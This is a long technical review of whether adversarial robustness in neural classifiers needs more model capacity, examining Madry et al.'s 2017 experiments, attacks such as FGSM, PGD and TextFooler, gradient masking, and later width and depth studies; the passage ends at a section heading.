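# Model capacity and adversarial robustness: the Madry et al. account and its limits

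## Adversarial examples, adversarial training and what capacity means

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as a photograph or a film review, and returns one label from a fixed list. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within stated limits, to make the network misclassify it. An early account, *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), described small changes to images that produced large changes in a deep network's output. Researchers have since looked for ways to make networks resist such inputs, and have asked whether this requires larger networks. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) argued that a network needs significantly more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify ordinary inputs. The claim is hard to test, partly because "capacity" has several meanings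 and partly because a weak attack can make a network look more robust than it is.

### The min-max objective

Mądry and colleagues first define a perturbation set S, which contains every perturbation δ the attacker may apply to an input x. For images, S usually contains every δ that changes each pixel by at most ε. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual ε is 8 on the 0-to-255 brightness scale, or about 0.031 on a 0-to-1 scale. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits in nearly pure black and white, it is 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale.

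Ordinary training chooses the network's parameters θ to make the average loss L small, where the loss grows as the network gives less probability to the correct label y. Adversarial training changes the target:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The inner maximum is the highest loss an attacker can cause with a permitted perturbation, given the network and the input. The trainer solves the outer minimum by choosing parameters that make the average of these losses as low as possible. In practice, the trainer attacks each batch of examples and then updates the parameters on the attacked versions.

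If the worst loss at an input is small enough, no perturbation in S can fool the network there. But finding the true maximum for a deep network is generally infeasible, so training uses the perturbations an attack finds, which may not be the worst ones. The protection also extends little beyond S. For example, a network trained only against small changes to every pixel gains limited resistance to other kinds of perturbations.

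### One step and many steps

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). The gradient of the loss with respect to the input gives the rate at which the loss changes as each pixel brightens. FGSM keeps only the signs of these rates and moves every pixel by the full ε in the direction that increases the loss, producing x + ε·sign(∇L).

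This crude step works because many small changes add up. Suppose a linear score over the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit has weights that average 0.05 in magnitude, and ε = 0.25. Each pixel changes by at most a quarter of its range, but the score changes by 0.25 × 0.05 × 784 = 9.8. For a linear two-class model, FGSM finds the exact worst case. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell 3s from 7s, and the attack raised its error rate from 1.6 percent to 99 percent.

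Deep networks are nonlinear, so a single long step can overshoot. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many shorter steps, recomputes the gradient each time, and returns to the perturbation set whenever a step leaves it. A two-pixel image shows the difference. Let x = (0.50, 0.40) and ε = 0.10, and let the loss be x₁ − 10(x₂ − 0.37)², which starts at 0.491.

- FGSM: the gradient at x is (1, −0.6), so the first pixel goes up by 0.10 and the second goes down by 0.10. The result is (0.60, 0.30), with a loss of 0.551.
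- PGD with steps of 0.06: the first step reaches (0.56, 0.34). The gradient there is (1, +0.6), because the second pixel has passed the peak at 0.37. The next step gives (0.62, 0.40). Since 0.62 breaks the limit of 0.60, PGD clips it and lands on (0.60, 0.40), with a loss of 0.591.

The true maximum is 0.600, at (0.60, 0.37). PGD with this step size never reaches it because the second pixel alternates between 0.40 and 0.34. An attack with a badly chosen step size can make a model look more robust than it is. For CIFAR-10, Madry and colleagues trained against seven PGD steps of size 2 within ε = 8, starting each time from a random point in the set.

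### Attacks on text

An attacker can brighten a pixel by 3 percent, but words can't be changed by a percentage, so text attacks tend to search among replacement words. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, a common attack of this kind designed for an attacker who sees only the model's labels and confidence scores.

TextFooler first ranks the words in a text by how far the model's confidence in the correct label falls when each is deleted on its own. It then drops filler words such as "the" and "when" from the ranking. Starting with the top-ranked word, it collects up to 50 close synonyms and discards any that have the wrong part of speech or change the meaning of the text too much, as measured by a separate sentence-encoding model. If any remaining synonyms change the model's predicted label, the attack picks the one of these that best preserves the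 meaning and stops. Otherwise, it keeps the synonym that lowers the model's confidence most and moves to the next word.

The most relevant target is BERT, a Google language model that learns from a large body of text (pre-training) before further training on a particular task (fine-tuning). Jin and colleagues attacked a version with 110 million parameters on IMDB film reviews. Its accuracy fell from 90.9 to 13.6 percent when they changed about 6 percent of the words. The accuracy of a simple convolutional network fell from 89.2 percent to zero. This difference is weak evidence about size, since BERT also differs from the convolutional network in architecture and pre-training.

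The perturbation set for text is looser than a limit on pixel changes. It includes any rewording that meets a minimum similarity score from another model. TextFooler tries only a tiny part of this set, so a review may have an adversarial rewording even if TextFooler finds none. Training and testing also often use different perturbation sets. For example, Zheng, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Lottery Tickets for Pre-trained Language Models*, trained against small numerical perturbations of the model's input and then tested with attacks that rewrite the text.

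### Measuring robustness

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that an image classifier still labels correctly under a stated attack. For text classifiers, this is usually called accuracy under attack. Attack success rate is the share of inputs labeled correctly before the attack that the model mislabels under it.

Zheng and colleagues report that a BERT model fine-tuned on IMDB has a clean accuracy of 94.1 percent, an accuracy under TextFooler of 12.2 percent, and an attack success rate of 87.0 percent. The attack success rate follows from the two accuracies, since (94.1 − 12.2) / 94.1 = 0.870.

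The choice of measure can determine which of two models looks more robust. Suppose a small model has 80 percent accuracy on clean inputs and 40 percent under attack, while a large one has 95 and 45 percent. The large model is more accurate under attack, but it also has a higher attack success rate, since attacks cause errors on about 53 percent of the inputs it had classified correctly, against 50 percent for the small model.

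The choice of ε can also change how defences rank. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) tested published defences over a range of ε instead of at one fixed value. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations measured in Euclidean distance, 17 defences moved at least five places in the ranking. A larger network that beats a smaller one at ε = 8/255 may not beat it at 16/255.

### Gradient masking

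A model's accuracy under any attack is only an upper bound on its robustness, because an attack can miss adversarial examples that exist. The results don't distinguish these misses from cases where no adversarial example exists. Gradient masking often causes such misses. Adversarial examples lie nearby, but the model's gradients don't help the attack find them.

A network's gradient can vanish simply because its class scores are large. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 leaves every decision unchanged, but the probability of the top class then rounds to 1, and both the loss and its gradient round to zero. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) describes a CIFAR-10 defence with this problem. Under an improved PGD attack on the standard loss, its robust accuracy was 79.67 percent, barely below its clean accuracy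 of 81.30 percent. A broader set of attacks reduced its robust accuracy to 40.22 percent.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from that year's ICLR conference. Seven relied on masked gradients, using operations without a usable derivative, randomness at test time, or computation so deep that gradients vanished or exploded. They broke six of the seven completely and one partially. For example, when an operation had no derivative, they ran the network forward as designed but substituted a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues kept 47 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack.

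Athalye and colleagues also list warning signs of gradient masking: one-step attacks beat iterative ones, attacks without access to the model beat attacks with it, random guessing finds adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks miss, a larger ε doesn't make attacks more successful, or even unlimited perturbation fails on some inputs. These signs help detect masking, but their absence doesn't rule it out. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) constructed a model with masked gradients that shows none of the signs, in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*.

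Each defence can obstruct an attack in its own way, so a fair test needs an attack adapted to that defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen published defences they examined, even though the designers of almost all of them had already tried some adaptive attack. They concluded that designing such attacks cannot be automated.

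AutoAttack, a suite built by Croce and Hein, automates as much of this testing as possible. It combines two versions of PGD that set their own step size, one of which uses a loss unaffected by rescaling the model's outputs; an attack that looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label; and a random search that uses no gradients. An input counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. Across 49 models without random components, AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all but one case, and the drop exceeded ten percentage points in 13 cases. The robust accuracy of the CIFAR-10 model from Madry et al. fell by only three points, from 47.04 to 44.04 percent.

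AutoAttack is now the standard suite for images, and RobustBench, the main public ranking of robust classifiers, relies on it. It should be treated as a minimal test, as Croce and Hein proposed. In *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied a defence that pairs each real class with a dummy class and converts a dummy answer back into the real one. AutoAttack pushed inputs into the dummy class, where they were still classified correctly, and measured the defence's robust accuracy at 58.61 percent. An attack that steered inputs away from both the real class and its dummy cut that to 29.52 percent.

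Masking also occurs in undefended networks. Lee and Chandrakasan (2020), in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, attacked a small, conventionally trained CIFAR-10 network with FGSM at ε = 4/255 and measured 28.66 percent accuracy. When they corrected for near-zero losses and non-differentiable operations, accuracy fell to 6.89 percent. They also used model capacity as a case study. If widening a network also changes the scale of its scores, accuracy under a weak attack will mix the effect of capacity with the effect of scale.

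### What capacity means

Capacity is the range of functions that a network can represent. Researchers rarely measure it directly and instead use stand-ins such as parameter count (the number of adjustable weights), width (the number of units or filters in a layer) and depth (the number of layers). Parameter count grows faster with width than with depth. Two adjacent layers of 64 units have 4,096 weights between them. Doubling the width of both layers raises that to 16,384, whereas doubling the number of layers in a network only roughly doubles its total weights. Mądry and colleagues varied width and kept depth fixed, so their experiments test only one kind of capacity.

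Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that a network with one hidden layer and enough units can approximate essentially any function, including functions that resist attack, but that training is not guaranteed to find them. Capacity can therefore also mean the set of functions that a given training procedure can reach from a given starting point with the available data. Pre-training can change this set without adding parameters.

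In an early experiment, Goodfellow and colleagues widened an MNIST network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer and trained it on FGSM examples. Its error rate on such examples was 17.9 percent, against 89.4 percent for a network of the same kind without adversarial training. Because both size and training changed, the improvement cannot be credited to either alone.

### The Lipschitz constant

The Lipschitz constant, the most that a function's output can change per unit of change in its input, is a more direct measure of sensitivity. If a classifier chooses between two labels by the sign of its output f(x), and f has Lipschitz constant K, then no perturbation of size ε can change the label of an input x for which |f(x)| exceeds Kε.

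*Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (2018) gives the usual way to bound K: find a constant for each layer and multiply. When the largest change to any one input sets the size of a perturbation, a layer's constant is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row of its weight matrix. Consider a network with two inputs and two hidden units,

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − 2x₂), h₂ = max(0, 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂), f = 2h₁ − h₂.

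The first layer has row sums of 3 and 1, so its constant is 3. The output layer's constant is 2 + 1 = 3, and that of max(0, ·) is 1. Multiplying these constants gives a bound of 9. The true constant is smaller. When both units are active, f = 1.5x₁ − 4.5x₂, which changes by at most 6 per unit change in the input, and f changes by at most 1 for the same change when only h₂ is active.

Such gaps widen in real networks. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) notes that the bound grows exponentially with depth, while the network may be much flatter around any particular input. For random Gaussian weights, *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks* (2021) derives a bound that also rises with width. A small bound rules out adversarial examples, but a large bound does not show that any exist. The growth of these bounds therefore does not show that bigger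 networks are more fragile, which would contradict the 2017 claim.

### Pruning, quantisation and distillation

Pruning sets weights to zero or removes whole units, and sparsity is the share of weights removed. Zheng and colleagues write a pruned network as the original weights multiplied by a mask of zeros and ones. The pruned network has fewer active parameters and can represent only a subset of the functions it could before, but its layers become narrower only if whole units are removed.

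Pruning has a less obvious effect on sensitivity. Zeroing a weight can never raise the layer-by-layer bound given above, but it can raise the true constant. Deleting the weight on x₁ in h₂ leaves the bound at 9, but with both units active f becomes 2x₁ − 4.5x₂, and the true constant rises from 6 to 6.5 because the deleted weight had been cancelling part of another. Fine-tuning after pruning then changes the remaining weights.

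Quantisation stores weights, and sometimes the activations that pass between layers, with fewer bits. It keeps every parameter and leaves width and depth unchanged, but it reduces the number of values each weight can take, to 16 with four bits. BERT's 110 million parameters take up 440 megabytes at 32 bits each and 55 megabytes at four. Pruning would have to remove seven of every eight weights to save about as much, leaving about 14 million. Pruning at that level should hurt robustness far more than quantisation if robustness depends on the number of parameters, whereas quantisation should hurt it more if robustness depends on the precision of the weights. Rounding the weights can also raise or lower the network's Lipschitz constant.

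Rounding also produces step functions, whose gradient is zero almost everywhere, which can cause gradient masking. Serban (2020), in *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*, cites work in which networks with one-bit weights sometimes seemed more robust than full-precision ones for this reason. One of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke took a majority vote among a full-precision network, one with four-bit weights and one with two-bit weights. To attack it, they averaged the three networks' probabilities and ran 100 steps of PGD with a workable gradient estimate, which reduced its accuracy to 1.5 percent at ε = 0.031.

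Knowledge distillation trains a small model, the student, to imitate the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. The student has fewer parameters and usually less width or depth. It need not inherit any of the teacher's weights, and its Lipschitz constant depends on its own training. A student that matches the teacher on ordinary inputs may not match it on nearby perturbed inputs. An older technique, defensive distillation, used the same procedure to protect against attacks rather than to save space. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) recounts that attacks on defensive distillation had a reported success rate of 0.5 percent, but that Carlini and Wagner built an attack in 2017 that succeeded every time. Lee and Chandrakasan attribute the original figure to near-zero losses, the same masking that results from multiplying a network's scores by 1,000.

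## The 2017 argument and the experiments behind it

Madry and colleagues base their case for capacity on the min-max objective. Even the parameters that minimize this objective may leave a high loss under attack, and the classifier is both accurate and robust only if the minimum is near zero. For a given task and perturbation set, that minimum depends on the network's architecture, which determines the functions it can represent.

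They then argue that resisting attacks takes a richer set of functions than classifying clean inputs. An attacker who can change every coordinate by up to ε can move each data point anywhere in a box around it, so a robust boundary has to separate the boxes, not just the points. In their drawing, a straight line separates two groups of points but cuts through the boxes around them, so a robust boundary has to curve. This shows that robustness can require a more complicated boundary, but experiments are needed to tell whether it does for digits or photographs.

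### Three points and three squares

In a three-point example, two negative points lie at (0, 0) and (4, 0) and one positive point lies at (2, 1). The horizontal line at height 0.5 separates the two classes. If an attacker can move each coordinate by up to 0.8, each point can land anywhere in a square 1.6 wide. The negative squares reach up to height 0.8 and the positive square reaches down to 0.2, so the line no longer separates the classes.

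Every other straight line fails too. The points (0, 0.8) and (4, 0.8) belong to the negative squares, and any line with both on its negative side also has their midpoint, (2, 0.8), on that side, even though the midpoint lies inside the positive square. The rule "positive if x₁ is between 1 and 3" works because the positive square runs from x₁ = 1.2 to 2.8, while one negative square ends at 0.8 and the other starts at 3.2.

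A network can express this rule with two hidden units:

f = K(1 − max(0, x₁ − 2) − max(0, 2 − x₁)),

where K is any positive number and the answer is "positive" when f is above zero. With only one such unit, the boundary is always a straight line. So in this example ordinary classification needs no hidden units and robust classification needs two. Goodfellow and colleagues had made the general point in 2014: a linear model cannot stay constant around each training point and also give different outputs at different points.

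The difference also appears in the loss. With the usual logistic loss, the best linear classifier under attack has both weights at zero. It gives every point a 2/3 probability of being negative, and its average loss is 0.637. The two-unit network reaches 0.018 with K = 20, and a larger K brings the loss arbitrarily close to zero. A linear classifier can label all three clean points correctly, but it loses that accuracy under adversarial training.

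Extra capacity matters in this example only when ε is at least 0.5 and less than 1, where the boundary has to bend to separate the squares. Below 0.5, a straight line still separates them. At 1 and above, squares of opposite classes overlap, and no classifier of any size is robust at all three points.

### Earlier evidence from ImageNet

Two papers from 2016 had already linked model size to robustness. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* argued that resilience to adversarial examples requires more capacity, and that more capacity requires more data to prevent overfitting. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio measured the effect of model size on robustness using ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs than CIFAR-10. They multiplied the number of filters in every layer of Inception v3, a convolutional network, by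 a factor between 0.5 and 2. They trained each size twice, once on clean images alone and once on a mixture of clean images and one-step adversarial examples.

Clean accuracy kept rising with network size, so the experiments measured robustness as the ratio of accuracy under attack to clean accuracy. With adversarial training, this ratio rose consistently as the network grew, and it approached 1 against one-step attacks at double the original size. Without adversarial training, it peaked at an intermediate size and then fell.

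These results are much weaker evidence about stronger attacks. At ε = 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, the adversarially trained network of normal size kept 74.5 percent accuracy under a one-step attack but only 3.0 percent under a many-step attack. Larger networks usually did better against many-step attacks too, with some exceptions, but none came near a ratio of 1. Kurakin and colleagues also trained on many-step examples, without benefit, and suggested that much larger models might be necessary. Mądry and colleagues succeeded with many-step training the following year, on smaller images.

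### Digits: doubling a small network

For MNIST, Mądry and colleagues began with a convolutional network that had 2 filters in its first layer, 4 in its second, and then a hidden layer of 64 units. They doubled all three numbers repeatedly, up to 32, 64 and 1,024. The hidden layer has 12,544 incoming weights in the smallest network and about 3.2 million in the largest. They trained each size on clean digits, on FGSM examples and on PGD examples, with ε = 0.3.

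After PGD training, the largest network correctly labelled 98.8 percent of clean test digits and 89.3 percent under the strongest attack tested, which took 100 PGD steps from each of 20 random starting points.

After PGD training, the small networks gave every digit the same label, although ordinary training of the same networks produced accurate classifiers. Mądry and colleagues attribute this to capacity, saying that a small network has to sacrifice performance on clean digits to gain any robustness at all. The linear classifier in the three-point example fails in the same way, and there the cause is capacity, since no linear classifier has a lower loss under attack. However, an earlier version of the paper described small networks as failing to converge, which is a different explanation because training can fail to converge even when the network could represent a good solution.

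### Photographs: a network and a copy ten times wider

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues compared only two sizes of network. The smaller was a residual network (ResNet), a standard design with shortcuts around groups of layers. The larger was a copy ten times wider, with close to a hundred times as many weights. The table lists the narrow network's result first, then the wide one's, with ε = 8 and 20 steps for the PGD test.

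| Trained on | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under FGSM (%) | Accuracy under PGD (%) | Final training loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 92.7 → 95.2 | 27.5 → 32.7 | 0.8 → 3.5 | 0.00357 → 0.00371 |
| FGSM examples | 87.4 → 90.3 | 90.9 → 95.1 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0115 → 0.00557 |
| PGD examples | 79.4 → 87.3 | 51.7 → 56.1 | 43.7 → 45.8 | 1.11 → 0.0218 |

Among the PGD-trained networks, width raised clean accuracy by 7.9 points but robust accuracy by only 2.1. The wide network had a slightly higher attack success rate, 47.5 percent against 45.0, so it was the less robust of the two by the ratio that Kurakin and colleagues used. Mądry and colleagues report one figure for each network, with no spread over repeated training runs, so part of the 2.1 points may be chance.

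The training loss changed far more, falling from 1.11 to 0.0218. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 33 and 98 percent for the correct class on attacked training images. From this and the similar trend on MNIST, Mądry and colleagues conclude that the value of the min-max problem falls as capacity grows. This and the collapse of small networks are two of their five observations about capacity and training. The other three are weaker evidence that greater capacity helps.

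One observation from the 2017 experiments is that capacity helps even without adversarial training. Among networks trained on clean images, the wide one was 5.2 points more accurate under FGSM than the narrower one, though it still failed on 96.5 percent of images under PGD. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) tested this observation by widening conventionally trained networks. The gradients shrank as the networks grew, which made gradient-based attacks less effective. But the wider networks were not robust to the Carlini–Wagner attack, which treats the search for a perturbation as a separate optimisation problem. The apparent gain was therefore a form of gradient masking, and the same may be true of the 5.2-point gain in 2017.

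They also found that FGSM training gives no protection against PGD when ε is large. Both FGSM-trained networks had zero accuracy under PGD, yet both did better on FGSM examples than on clean images. Kurakin and colleagues had named this effect label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to compute its perturbation, which is so predictable that a network can learn to recognise the label from it. The wide network learned to do this better than the narrow one, so its extra capacity went into fitting a weak attack. Its accuracy on FGSM examples was 95.1 percent, against 90.9 percent for the narrow network.

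The last observation by Mądry and colleagues concerns transfer attacks, in which the attacker builds adversarial examples on one network and uses them against another. They trained each CIFAR-10 network twice from different starting weights and attacked one copy with examples made on the other. With PGD training, the narrow network kept 57.7 percent accuracy under this attack and the wide one 64.2 percent. Most of that gap reflects the wide network's higher clean accuracy, since the narrow network kept 72.7 percent of its own clean accuracy and the wide one 73.5 percent. With ordinary training, the wide network did worse than the narrow one, with zero accuracy compared with 6.6 percent.

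### Three sources of robust error

The argument from architecture is sound but limited. A wide network can reproduce any narrow one of the same design by setting its extra weights to zero, so its lowest possible loss under attack cannot be higher. But that minimum may be no lower than the narrow network's, and even if it is, training may not reach it. A network with a low loss on attacked training images may also have a high loss on new ones.

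Splitting the error into parts keeps these possibilities separate. Let R(f) be the average worst-case loss of a classifier f over all the inputs it might meet, and let R* be the lowest value that any classifier can reach. For a given architecture, let f_best be the network with the lowest R, f_fit the network with the lowest worst-case loss on the training examples, and f_out the network that training actually returns. Then

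$$R(f_{\text{out}}) = R^* + \underbrace{R(f_{\text{best}})-R^*}_{\text{approximation}} + \underbrace{R(f_{\text{fit}})-R(f_{\text{best}})}_{\text{estimation}} + \underbrace{R(f_{\text{out}})-R(f_{\text{fit}})}_{\text{optimisation}}$$

Approximation error comes from the limits of the architecture, estimation error from limited data, and optimisation error from the training procedure. A larger network of the same design cannot have a higher approximation error, but its estimation and optimisation errors may be higher or lower.

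Theorists usually study these parts in pairs. *Non-Asymptotic Bounds for Adversarial Excess Risk under Misspecified Models* (2023) bounds the error of adversarial training by the sum of an approximation term and a generalisation term, which covers the gap between training data and new data. *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training* (2022) treats generalisation and optimisation together and finds a tension between them. Under attack, its bound contains an extra term that grows with ε and with the size and number of training steps. Longer training can therefore fit the training set better but make the network worse on new inputs. The optimisation error can be negative, because a network that stops training early may do better on new inputs than the one that fits the training set best.

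The remaining term, R*, is a property of the task. Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, compare two artificial tasks in which every pixel value is random. The label depends on whether one particular pixel is above half brightness in the first task, and on whether the average of all the pixels is in the second. A flat boundary solves either task perfectly on clean inputs. For inputs the size of a CIFAR-10 image and ε = 8/255, their formulas imply that an attacker can fool a perfectly accurate classifier on about 6 percent of inputs in the one-pixel task and on at least 92 percent in the averaging task, where nearly every input lies close to the boundary. Both boundaries are equally simple, and a larger network would not help, because inputs fill the whole space and a classifier cannot move its boundary without making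 mistakes on clean inputs.

### Overfitting in the wide network

Madry and colleagues define their objective as an average over all inputs, but the losses they report are for training examples. The fall in loss from 1.11 to 0.0218 means that the wide network fitted the attacked training images much better, but it does not measure estimation error.

Three of the 2017 paper's five authors returned to this gap in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018). They trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 until it fully fitted the training set under attack. It classified only 47 percent of attacked test images correctly, about 50 percentage points lower than in training. Its accuracy on clean test images was about 87 percent, so most of the failure to generalise appeared only under attack. On MNIST, robust accuracy in training and testing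 was similar.

This probably explains the uneven CIFAR-10 results of 2017. The narrow network fitted its attacked training images poorly, so some of its error came from approximation or optimisation. The wide network had almost no training error, so most of its error on new images came from overfitting. Widening it further could lower the training loss only slightly, and would help on new images only if it also reduced the overfitting.

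Schmidt and colleagues also proved that a shortage of data can by itself prevent robust classification. They studied a simple task with two classes, each a Gaussian cloud in d dimensions. When the clouds have a suitable spread, a single training example is enough for a clean error of at most 1 percent, but robust classification needs on the order of ε²√d examples, up to a logarithmic factor. This bound applies to every learning algorithm and every kind of model, so a bigger network cannot remove the need for more data.

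### Why the small networks collapsed

Later experiments suggest that optimisation difficulties caused much of the MNIST collapse, which otherwise looks like the best evidence that robustness needs capacity. In *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020) used the same family of MNIST networks with a larger ε of 0.4. Networks at two and four times the smallest width failed to converge when ε was constant throughout training, but trained successfully when ε started at zero and increased gradually.

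They trace such failures partly to dead units. A unit of the form max(0, ·) is dead if it outputs zero on every training input. Dead units do not react to perturbations, so adversarial training tends to favour them. If every unit in a layer dies, the network gives the same output for every training input and no gradient reaches earlier layers, so training cannot recover.

Narrow layers are more likely to die completely. If each unit had an independent 50 percent chance of dying, a layer with 2 filters would die completely in one run out of four, and a layer with 32 filters in about one run out of four billion. Real units do not die independently, but narrow layers are still at greater risk, and Liu and colleagues found that smaller models were more likely to have dead layers.

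A large ε also makes the rest of training harder. Early on, the gradients are small and the network stays near its starting weights. Later, a tiny change in the weights can move the worst perturbation to a different part of the perturbation set, which makes the gradient jump. Liu and colleagues proved that for linear classifiers, once ε is large enough, setting all the weights to zero minimises the adversarial loss, as in the three-point example. The theorem does not extend to deep networks, where training may get stuck at a constant classifier even if it does not minimise the loss.

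A small network can be robust even when adversarially training it directly fails. In *Adversarial Robustness vs. Model Compression, or Both?*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2019) adversarially trained their smallest MNIST network directly and got 11.35 percent accuracy. When they instead pruned a network four times as wide down to the same size, the pruned network had 89.41 percent accuracy under attack.

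When Mądry and colleagues inspected the first layer of their robust 2017 MNIST network, they found that it used only 3 of its 32 filters, each with a single non-zero weight. The layer in effect produced three copies of the image, each with pixels below a different brightness threshold set to zero, which removes small perturbations to dark pixels. The trained network needed very little of the layer's width, though training may have needed more to reach such a solution. When the team built these features into a network by hand and skipped adversarial training, PGD fooled it on every test image.

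Training choices also matter in networks that do not collapse. On CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues raised the robust accuracy of an 18-layer residual network under PGD from 45.0 to 46.5 percent just by increasing ε gradually. That 1.5-point gain is not far below the 2.1 points that Mądry and colleagues got from a tenfold increase in width, although the networks and training settings differ.

### Necessary or sufficient

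Mądry and colleagues call capacity "crucial for robustness", which could mean that a small network cannot be robust or that a large one will be. Their own results rule out the second reading. Their wide network had close to a hundred times as many weights as the narrower one, yet it still scored 3.5 percent under PGD after ordinary training and zero after FGSM training. They do not claim that size is sufficient, and they recommend combining a high-capacity network with the strongest available attack during training. *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?* (2024) proves that, for small enough perturbations, very large networks have infinitely many solutions that fit the attacked training data perfectly and also generalise well under attack, but it leaves open whether any training algorithm finds them.

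It is harder to test whether high capacity is necessary for robustness. The claim is that no choice of weights would make a smaller network robust, but a failed training run tests only one way of choosing them. Proving the claim would require a mathematical lower bound on network size, while one small robust network is enough to refute it for that size and level of robustness. The pruned network of Ye and colleagues does so for the smallest MNIST design, at least as measured by the attack they used.

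The MNIST experiments support the narrower claim that direct PGD training at a fixed ε needs a wider network than ordinary training does. Ye and colleagues found that the network had to be at least four times the smallest width, which means about sixteen times as many weights. Anyone who trains networks this way needs the larger network, even if a smaller one could in principle be robust. The CIFAR-10 comparison is less informative, because the narrow network learned a useful classifier and came within 2.1 points of the wide one. Its high training loss could be due to too little capacity or to poor optimisation.

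Mądry and colleagues also reworded the claim. They wrote of "a significantly larger capacity" in the earlier version and dropped "significantly" in the final one.

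## Tests of width and depth in image classifiers, 2019 to 2021

After the two-network comparison of 2017, other groups tested many more sizes, varied depth as well as width, and used stronger attacks. Larger networks usually did better after adversarial training, but typically by only a few percentage points, and changes to the training procedure often mattered as much.

### Depth on ImageNet

In *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, Xie and Yuille (2019) adversarially trained residual networks with 152 to 638 layers on ImageNet. They trained on 30-step PGD examples with ε = 16 on the 0-to-255 scale and tested with 2,000 steps. The attack had to make the network output a specific wrong label, drawn at random from the 1,000 classes, which is harder than making it output any wrong label.

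Increasing the depth of adversarially trained networks from 152 to 338 layers raised their accuracy under attack by 2.4 points, while the same increase raised the clean accuracy of conventionally trained networks by only 0.5 points. Conventionally trained networks improved little beyond 200 layers, but the robust accuracy of adversarially trained networks was still rising at 638. The deepest adversarially trained network also labelled 68.7 percent of clean images correctly, 6.1 points more than the one with 152 layers.

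Xie and Yuille conclude that a 152-layer network is still too shallow for adversarial training. They may be right, but the adversarially trained network had more room to improve. At 152 layers, its accuracy under attack was about 42 percent, while the conventionally trained network's accuracy on clean images was already 78.9 percent.

Some changes had larger effects than adding layers. The 152-layer network had 20.9 percent accuracy under attack when each training batch mixed clean and adversarial images, compared with 39.2 percent when it trained on adversarial images alone. Xie and Yuille traced the difference to batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations using their mean and variance over the batch. Clean and adversarial images have different statistics, and normalising them separately raised the mixed-batch network's accuracy to 38.3 percent. During testing, normalisation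 uses stored averages instead of each batch's own statistics. Using those averages during the last ten passes through the training data added 3.0 points, more than the extra 186 layers did.

Kurakin and colleagues also trained on mixed batches in their 2016 ImageNet experiments, so their trouble with many-step attacks may have come partly from normalisation, not just from a lack of capacity.

### Robust overfitting

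Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that training for longer can reduce robust accuracy in adversarial training, although it usually helps or does no harm in conventional training. They repeated the 2017 CIFAR-10 experiment and measured robust accuracy on test images throughout training. It peaked at 56.8 percent shortly after the first scheduled cut in the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update. It then dropped to 48.6 percent, even though the loss on attacked training images kept falling.

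Rice and colleagues found that training for too long lowers robust test accuracy, which they call robust overfitting, on all four image datasets they tried. On ImageNet, continuing to train a published model reduced its robust accuracy from 37.3 to 14.5 percent. The remedy is early stopping, or keeping the weights from the best point in training. To choose that point without using the test set, they held back 1,000 training images. An 18-layer residual network chosen this way reached 53.1 percent robust accuracy, compared with 53.3 percent at the best point on the test set.

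The 8.2 points lost to overfitting on CIFAR-10 are almost four times the 2.1 points that Mądry and colleagues gained from a tenfold increase in width. Which network size does better can therefore depend on when training stops. The wide network scores 48.6 percent at the end of training, below the 53.1 percent of the 18-layer network stopped early. If both stop early, the wide network leads by more than three points.

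The wide network of 2017 scored 45.8 percent, much nearer to the end-of-training figure than to the peak. The original comparison may therefore have understated the benefit of width, since the narrow network had fitted its training images poorly and probably lost less accuracy to overfitting.

Rice and colleagues also trained wide residual networks of different widths and found robust overfitting in all of them. At the end of training, robust test error showed double descent, in which error falls, rises and then falls again as networks grow. When each network was measured at its best point in training, error kept falling as width increased. Extra width and extra training time both help a network fit its training set, but extra width improved robustness to new attacks, while training past the best point reduced it.

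Early stopping also accounted for much of the apparent progress in training methods. TRADES, a leading variant of adversarial training, penalises a network when its output on a perturbed image differs from its output on the clean one. Its reported robust accuracy of 56.6 percent depended on early stopping. Plain PGD training, also stopped early, reached 57.7 percent with the same architecture and attack.

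### Width, depth and extra images on CIFAR-10

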